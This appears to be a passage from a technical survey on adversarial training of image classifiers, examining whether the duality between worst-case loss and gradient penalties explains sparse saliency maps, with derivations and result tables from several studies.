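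The two Swin-B networks differ in this way. At clean images, their loss gradients have the same average $\ell_2$ norm, 0.31, and their average largest curvatures are close, at 0.79 for the penalty-trained network and 0.75 for the adversarially trained one. But along the direction of a five-step PGD attack, the penalty-trained network's curvature rises sharply, and its loss and gradient norm overtake those of the other network. Its average deviation from linearity at random points in the ball is also more than twice the other network's. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that it may have overfitted to the clean images, the only points where training measured its gradient.

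The inequality also assumes that training finds the minimum. The ReLU experiment shows how badly this assumption can fail, because gradient descent uses derivatives, and two objectives with similar values can have very different derivatives.

The two networks can compute different functions even when their worst-case losses are close. In the earlier linear regression example, only the exact objective, not the conjugate penalty, could distinguish between perfect fits. The transformers also differ on the clean images they misclassify, where the adversarially trained one nearly always has a large loss gradient and the penalty-trained one often has a small one.

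Training can produce a robust network without explicitly aiming for a small gradient norm. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained a Swin-B to align the gradient of a class score with the edges in the image, with no penalty on the gradient's length. It reached 35.02% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 76.80% accuracy on clean images. The loss gradients may well have shrunk anyway, since robustness to small perturbations requires it.

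## Does the duality explain sparse saliency maps?

Networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks usually have sparser saliency maps than ordinary networks, with a few bright regions instead of scattered noise. The duality may explain this, because the conjugate of an $\ell_\infty$ budget is a multiple of the $\ell_1$ norm, and $\ell_1$ penalties tend to push small entries to zero, as the Lasso does with regression coefficients. This argument works almost unchanged for linear models. For deep networks, experiments support one of its predictions, that training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks but not $\ell_2$ attacks produces sparse maps, but parts of the argument are missing.

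### From the loss gradient to the logit's gradient

The conjugate penalty acts on the loss gradient, while a saliency map shows the gradient of an output. Let $p$ be the probability of the correct class and $L=-\log p$. With two classes, $p=1/(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the correct class's logit (the margin of the earlier sections). Then $\nabla p=p(1-p)\nabla m$, so

$$g=-\frac{\nabla p}{p}=-(1-p)\nabla m$$

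All three gradients lie along the same line and have the same pattern of bright and dark pixels. The penalty for an $\ell_\infty$ budget is

$$\varepsilon\|g\|_1=\frac{\varepsilon}{p}\|\nabla p\|_1=\varepsilon(1-p)\|\nabla m\|_1$$

Gong and colleagues print the factor $p$ where it should be $1/p$. This gives the least weight to the images that the network gets most wrong, when they should get the most. The error did not affect their training, because they computed the perturbations from the loss gradient itself.

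Many published maps show the gradient of the logit, on which the penalty has weight $\varepsilon(1-p)$. At $p=0.99$ this weight is 1% of $\varepsilon$. If a network is confident about its training images, a noisy logit map therefore adds almost nothing to its training loss.

For confident images, adversarial training penalizes large gradients in the saliency map more strongly than the first-order argument suggests. If the network is linear throughout the ball, its worst-case loss is $\log(1+e^{-m+\varepsilon\|\nabla m\|_1})$. The derivative of this with respect to $\|\nabla m\|_1$ is $\varepsilon(1-p')$, where $p'$ is the probability at the attacked image. The first-order argument has $1-p$ in place of $1-p'$. Suppose $m=5$ and the attack lowers it by 3. Then $1-p$ is 0.007 and $1-p'$ is 0.12, about 18 times as large.

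With more than two classes, the duality also can't rule out noise that is common to every logit's saliency map. Adding the same function of the image to every logit changes no probability, so it affects neither the loss nor the attack, but it adds that function's gradient to every saliency map.

A small $\ell_1$ norm also doesn't make a map sparse, since halving every entry halves the norm without changing which entries are zero. Sparsity arises when training penalizes the $\ell_1$ norm but the network must still produce a certain response. Suppose that two images differ by 1 in one pixel and by 0.5 in another, and a linear score has to differ by 1 between them. The weights with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm are $(0.8, 0.4)$, which use both pixels, while those with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm are $(1, 0)$, which use only the first.

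### Experiments on ImageNette

Gong and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B0, a small image network, on ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes. At each training step they perturbed the images with the closed-form best perturbation for the chosen penalty, so their "$\ell_1$" networks were trained with FGSM. They normalised the images to unit standard deviation, so a budget of 0.10 is presumably a tenth of a standard deviation rather than a tenth of the range from black to white.

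Sparsity was measured with the Gini index, which is 0 when all entries of the saliency map have the same magnitude and close to 1 when only one entry is nonzero. Rescaling the map does not change the index. For comparison, independent Gaussian noise has a Gini index of about 0.41.

Their other measure, DiffROAR, tests whether the map ranks pixels usefully. It removes the top-ranked pixels from one copy of the dataset and the bottom-ranked pixels from another, trains a new network on each copy, and compares the networks' accuracies. A higher score means the top-ranked pixels carry more information about the class. The table gives all three measures in percent.

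| Penalty | Gini index | DiffROAR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.53 | 1.81 | 89.04 |
| $\ell_1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ | 56.73 | 2.95 | 90.46 |
| $\ell_1$, $\varepsilon=0.05$ | 62.04 | 2.12 | 84.13 |
| $\ell_1$, $\varepsilon=0.10$ | 65.53 | 1.97 | 78.85 |
| Group norm, $\varepsilon=0.10$ | 50.07 | 2.57 | 86.83 |
| Group norm, $\varepsilon=1.00$ | 52.70 | 0.40 | 83.80 |
| Elastic net, $\varepsilon_1=0.01$, $\varepsilon_2=0.05$ | 57.35 | 3.24 | 87.67 |

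The Gini indices match the duality's prediction. The $\ell_1$ penalty gives the sparsest maps, and they get sparser as the budget grows. The group norm raises the index less, as expected, because it favours sparsity by patches and the index is computed over single pixels. The sparsest maps came with a 10-point drop in accuracy, but the smallest budget raised the index by 10 points without reducing accuracy.

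As a control, Gong and colleagues trained a network on images with added Gaussian noise. Its maps looked cleaner than those of an ordinary network but much noisier than those of the adversarially trained ones, so the direction of the perturbation matters. They also trained pairs of networks from different random seeds, with about a tenth of the training images swapped. The maps from a pair resembled each other much more when both networks were adversarially trained than when both were ordinary.

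### Two results that do not fit

If the conjugate penalty were the whole explanation, training on it directly should give the same maps. Gong and colleagues did this and got unstructured maps, which they attribute to the difficulty of optimising with a gradient penalty in the objective. The gradient jumps that made the ReLU network fail in Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' experiments are probably not the cause, because the standard EfficientNet uses the smooth SiLU activation.

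I would not read much into the failure, however, because others have made the same kind of penalty work.

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, fine-tuned an ImageNet ResNet-50 by double backpropagation, with weights from $10^4$ to $10^7$ on $\|g\|_2^2$. The more robust networks had visibly clearer maps, but because the penalty was $\ell_2$, those maps are weak evidence about sparsity. Gong and colleagues showed a few maps from one set-up, and a badly chosen penalty weight could have produced them. Neither paper reports a sparsity index for a network trained directly on the $\ell_1$ penalty.

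The other awkward result comes from experiments on CUB-GHA, a set of bird photographs with records of where experts looked. Gong and colleagues compared the most salient 5% of pixels with the most viewed 5%. Their weighted penalty raised the overlap from 33.4% to 50.6%, while accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%. An unweighted $\ell_2$ penalty kept the overlap between 31.8% and 34.2%, so the increase came from the weights.

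However, the weights were negative on the most-viewed pixels (those with more than half the maximum attention), so the perturbation $2\varepsilon w_ig_i$ points against the gradient there and lowers the loss.

The method still works to first order, for a reason that has nothing to do with a worst case. Training treats the perturbation as fixed, so the derivative of $\langle g,\delta\rangle$ with respect to the network's parameters is

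$$\sum_i 2\varepsilon w_ig_i\,\nabla_\theta g_i=\nabla_\theta\Big(\varepsilon\sum_i w_ig_i^2\Big)$$

This is true for weights of either sign. (Dividing by the gradient's norm, as they did, only rescales each image's contribution.) Training therefore enlarges the gradient where experts looked and shrinks it elsewhere. With a negative weight the sum is not convex, so it can't be the conjugate of any perturbation cost. The gaze result shows that perturbations can shape a saliency map, but it isn't evidence for the duality.

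### Linear models

Etmann and colleagues start from a linear classifier that predicts the sign of $\langle x,z\rangle$. Its saliency map is $z$, and the Euclidean distance from $x$ to the decision boundary is

$$\rho(x)=\frac{|\langle x,z\rangle|}{\|z\|_2}$$

They call the right-hand side the alignment between the image and the map. For a given image, it is largest when the map is a multiple of the image, so robustness makes the map look like the image. This is different from making the map sparse. For the image $x=(3,-4)$, the map $(3,-4)$ gives a distance of 5, while the sparse map $(0,-1)$ gives only 4.

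The order reverses under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, where the distance is $|\langle x,z\rangle|/\|z\|_1$. This distance is 3.57 for the map that copies the image and 4 for the sparse map.

For ReLU networks, the equality between robustness and alignment holds in a linearised form if the network has no bias terms and the saliency map is computed from the difference between the logits of the predicted class and its nearest competitor. Using this difference also removes any noise the logits share. With biases, the alignment is only one part of an upper bound on the linearised distance.

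In their experiments, networks with higher median robustness also had higher median alignment on both MNIST and ImageNet, though the alignment levelled off on MNIST. For individual images, robustness and alignment were closely correlated on MNIST but showed no visible correlation on ImageNet. A network's robustness therefore helps predict what its maps look like on average, but the robustness of a single ImageNet photograph is almost no use for predicting the alignment of its map.

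Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, deal with sparsity itself. They take a linear score with labels $y=\pm1$ and a convex loss, and centre each feature so that its two class means are opposite. The strength of feature $i$ is $a_i=\mathbb{E}[yx_i]$, half the difference between the means. Suppose that the feature is independent of the others once the label is known. In one step of adversarial training, the expected movement of a nonzero weight $w_i$ away from zero is then at most

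$$c\,\big(\mathrm{sign}(w_i)\,a_i-\varepsilon\big)$$

where $c\ge0$ is the average slope of the loss at the attacked inputs. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the weight of a feature of strength 0.03 shrinks at a rate of at least $0.07c$, while that of a feature of strength 0.3 can go on growing. The budget acts as a threshold below which the network stops using a feature.

Each result describes a single training step, not the final weights. A weight at exactly zero moves away again in the direction of $a_i$, so training leaves weak weights near zero rather than exactly at zero. The theorem also requires a feature, or a group of features, to be independent of the rest, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly dependent.

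A linear model with sparse weights has a sparse saliency map, because the gradient of its output is a multiple of $w$. Chalasani and colleagues prove the same for integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image to the actual one and multiplies that average, pixel by pixel, by the difference between the two images.

Integrated gradients give an exact counterpart of the conjugate penalty. The integrated-gradients vector is the average loss gradient along the line from $x$ to $x+\delta$, multiplied entry by entry by $\delta$. Its entries add up to the change in the loss. For the worst perturbation they are all positive, so their sum is the vector's $\ell_1$ norm. For convex losses that fall as the margin grows, the clean loss plus the largest such norm is exactly the worst-case loss. The conjugate penalty differs only in using the gradient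 at $x$ instead of the average gradient.

Their experiments compared adversarial training with an ordinary $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights. The table gives the rise in the Gini index of the integrated gradients, with the loss of accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | Model | Adversarial training | $\ell_1$ penalty on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | Logistic regression | 0.17 (0.9%) | 0.15 (0.1%) |
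| Mushroom | Logistic regression | 0.06 (2.5%) | 0.06 (2.6%) |
| MNIST | Convolutional | 0.06 (0.8%) | 0.004 (0.4%) |
| Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional | 0.06 (4.7%) | 0.008 (3.4%) |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 0.081 (0.57%) | 0.022 (1.51%) |

The two methods are about equally effective in logistic regression, where the weights and the gradient are proportional. In deep networks, where they are not proportional, the weight penalty is much less effective. This favours the duality as an explanation, because the duality puts the $\ell_1$ norm on the gradient.

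### A theorem for two-layer networks

Lunk and colleagues go beyond linear models, to networks with one hidden layer of $m_n$ ReLU units trained on $n$ examples with two classes:

$$f(x)=b_0+\sum_{j=1}^{m_n}a_j\max(0,\langle w_j,x\rangle+b_j)$$

Their objective adds two penalties to the average clean loss:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(f(x_i),y_i)+\varepsilon_n\widehat{\mathrm{TV}}_{\varepsilon_n}(f)+\frac{\lambda_n}{2}\sum_j\big(a_j^2+\|w_j\|_2^2\big)$$

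The middle term is the nonlocal total variation on the training set, and the last is weight decay. The theorem lets the dataset and the network grow while both penalties fade, under the conditions

$$\frac{\log^{3/2}n}{\varepsilon_n\sqrt n}\to0,\qquad\frac{1}{\varepsilon_n\sqrt{m_n}}\to0,\qquad\frac{\lambda_n}{\varepsilon_n}\to\alpha\in(0,\infty)$$

Then, along a subsequence, the trained networks converge to a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all such classifiers, the limit minimises

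$$\mathbb{E}\|\nabla f(x)\|_*+\alpha[f]$$

where $[f]$ is the smallest weight-decay cost of representing $f$ by an infinitely wide network. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks the first term is the average $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient. If $f$ is linear with weights $w$, the sum is $\|w\|_1+\alpha\|w\|_2$, which favours sparse weights. The proof uses Gamma-convergence.

With cross-entropy, $f$ is the logit, so the penalty acts on the logit's gradient without the factor $1-p$ and still applies to images the model classifies confidently. But without that factor, the objective is a variant of standard adversarial training. The theorem also assumes that training reaches the minimum or comes very close to it, and that the data density is positive everywhere in the input region, which is hardly true of photographs.

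The scaling conditions are far from practice. Lunk and colleagues suggest $m_n=n$ and $\varepsilon_n=\lambda_n=n^{-1/3}$, which makes the quantity in the first condition $\log^{3/2}n/n^{1/6}$. This quantity is about 5.9 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and drops below 1 only at around 25 trillion images.

A more basic difficulty is that the theorem explains sparsity only where several classifiers tie for the lowest expected loss. With cross-entropy there is no tie, because if label 1 has probability $q$ at some input, with $0<q<1$, the expected loss there has a single minimiser, the log odds $\log(q/(1-q))$. Since the density is positive everywhere, the best classifier is unique apart from a set of probability zero, and an $\ell_2$ attack would lead to the same limit as an $\ell_\infty$ attack. With the absolute loss, more than one output minimises the expected loss only where the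 two labels are equally likely.

Real training on a finite dataset has more freedom, because many networks fit the data about equally well and a penalty can affect which one training produces. A two-dimensional test by Lunk and colleagues is consistent with this. They made both labels equally likely in a central square and trained on 1,000 points with cross-entropy. Inside the square, training with $\ell_\infty$ attacks gave decision boundaries with stretches parallel to the axes, where the gradient has one nonzero entry. Training with $\ell_2$ attacks gave roughly diagonal boundaries there.

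### Tests on larger networks

Lunk and colleagues also measured gradients in networks that the theorem does not cover: ResNet-18s that they trained on CIFAR-10, with five random seeds per setting, and ResNet-50s that others had trained on ImageNet. As the $\ell_\infty$ budget grew, the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient fell and the share of entries below a fixed threshold rose. The second finding would follow from the first even if the maps kept their pattern, so they also computed Hoyer's sparsity measure, which ignores scale:

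$$\frac{\sqrt d-\|v\|_1/\|v\|_2}{\sqrt d-1}$$

It is 0 when all $d$ entries have the same magnitude and 1 when only one is nonzero. This measure also rose with the budget on both datasets.

The most telling experiment changed the norm of the attack. On CIFAR-10, training against $\ell_2$ attacks affected robust accuracy and the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient, but Hoyer sparsity did not rise and even fell slightly at larger budgets. Stronger weight decay also barely changed Hoyer sparsity. The $\ell_2$ result suggests that robustness alone does not make maps sparse. The tutorial *Robust Explainability* (2021) reports a related finding from earlier work that $\ell_2$-trained networks were better at emphasising important features and $\ell_\infty$-trained ones at identifying unimportant features.

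The maps are only loosely sparse, since a histogram of the ImageNet gradients showed very few entries at exactly zero and many close to it. In a test closer to the theorem, which trained two-layer networks to tell frogs from ships, the maps' Hoyer sparsity rose from 0.12 with ordinary training to 0.20 with adversarial training and 0.22 with the total variation penalty. Gaussian noise with as many entries as a CIFAR-10 image scores about 0.21, so both methods only made the maps about as sparse as noise.

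### Is a sparse map a more faithful one?

A saliency map is faithful if it marks the pixels that the network's output depends on. For very small changes to the image, every gradient is faithful by definition, so a noisy map may correctly describe a network that responds to thousands of weak features. Adversarial training produces a different network, whose cleaner map is not necessarily more faithful.

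Adversarial training might make saliency maps score better on tests of faithfulness. These tests usually remove whole pixels, which is a large change, and a gradient predicts the effect of a large change better when the network is close to linear. Qin and colleagues found that adversarial training with strong attacks makes networks much more linear.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, tested this on three datasets. Their faithfulness score, ROAD, measures how much a network's accuracy drops when the pixels the map ranks highest are removed, and a higher score is better. Each cell gives the value for ordinary training, then for adversarial training.

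| Dataset | Gini index, plain gradient | ROAD, plain gradient | ROAD, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.54, 0.74 | 0.22, 0.21 | 0.32, 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.49, 0.68 | 0.20, 0.23 | 0.42, 0.49 |
| ImageNette | 0.51, 0.53 | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.33, 0.40 |

Faithfulness hardly changed for plain gradients and improved on two of the three datasets for integrated gradients. The changes in faithfulness did not track the changes in sparsity for either method. Fashion-MNIST had the largest rise in the Gini index but no gain in faithfulness, while on ImageNette the integrated gradients became more faithful with little change in sparsity.

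The DiffROAR scores of Gong and colleagues support the same conclusion. A little adversarial training raised the score from 1.81 to 2.95, but larger $\ell_1$ budgets made the maps sparser and lowered it to 1.97. Gong and colleagues also argue that their method gains sparsity without losing fidelity, unlike methods that sparsify a finished map. But they measure fidelity against the network's plain gradient, which is also their map, so this measure could not have shown a loss.

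Their best evidence for sparse maps comes from synthetic images in which they knew which region distinguished the classes. With the $\ell_1$ penalty, the map highlighted 65% of that region, up from 44%, and 31% of the highlighted pixels lay inside it, up from 16%. This shows that the maps highlighted the informative pixels, but it doesn't quite show that the ordinary network's map was wrong, since that network may have relied on other parts of the image.

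Sparse saliency maps can also be less stable in one respect. Bhusal and colleagues added noise to images and found that adversarial training made the maps change less in absolute terms, but more relative to the change in the network's logits. The ratio of map change to logit change rose on all three datasets, for example from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10. This may be partly because a robust network's logits change less. Blurring the network's internal feature maps during adversarial training lowered the ratio again and kept most of the sparsity.

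They then showed plain gradient maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a five-point scale for how well the maps explained the decision, the students gave 2.08 to ordinary networks, 2.99 to adversarially trained ones and 3.33 to those with blurring. Many described the adversarially trained networks' maps as "sharper but incomplete". These ratings measure how convincing a map looks, since the students had no way to check which pixels the network had used.
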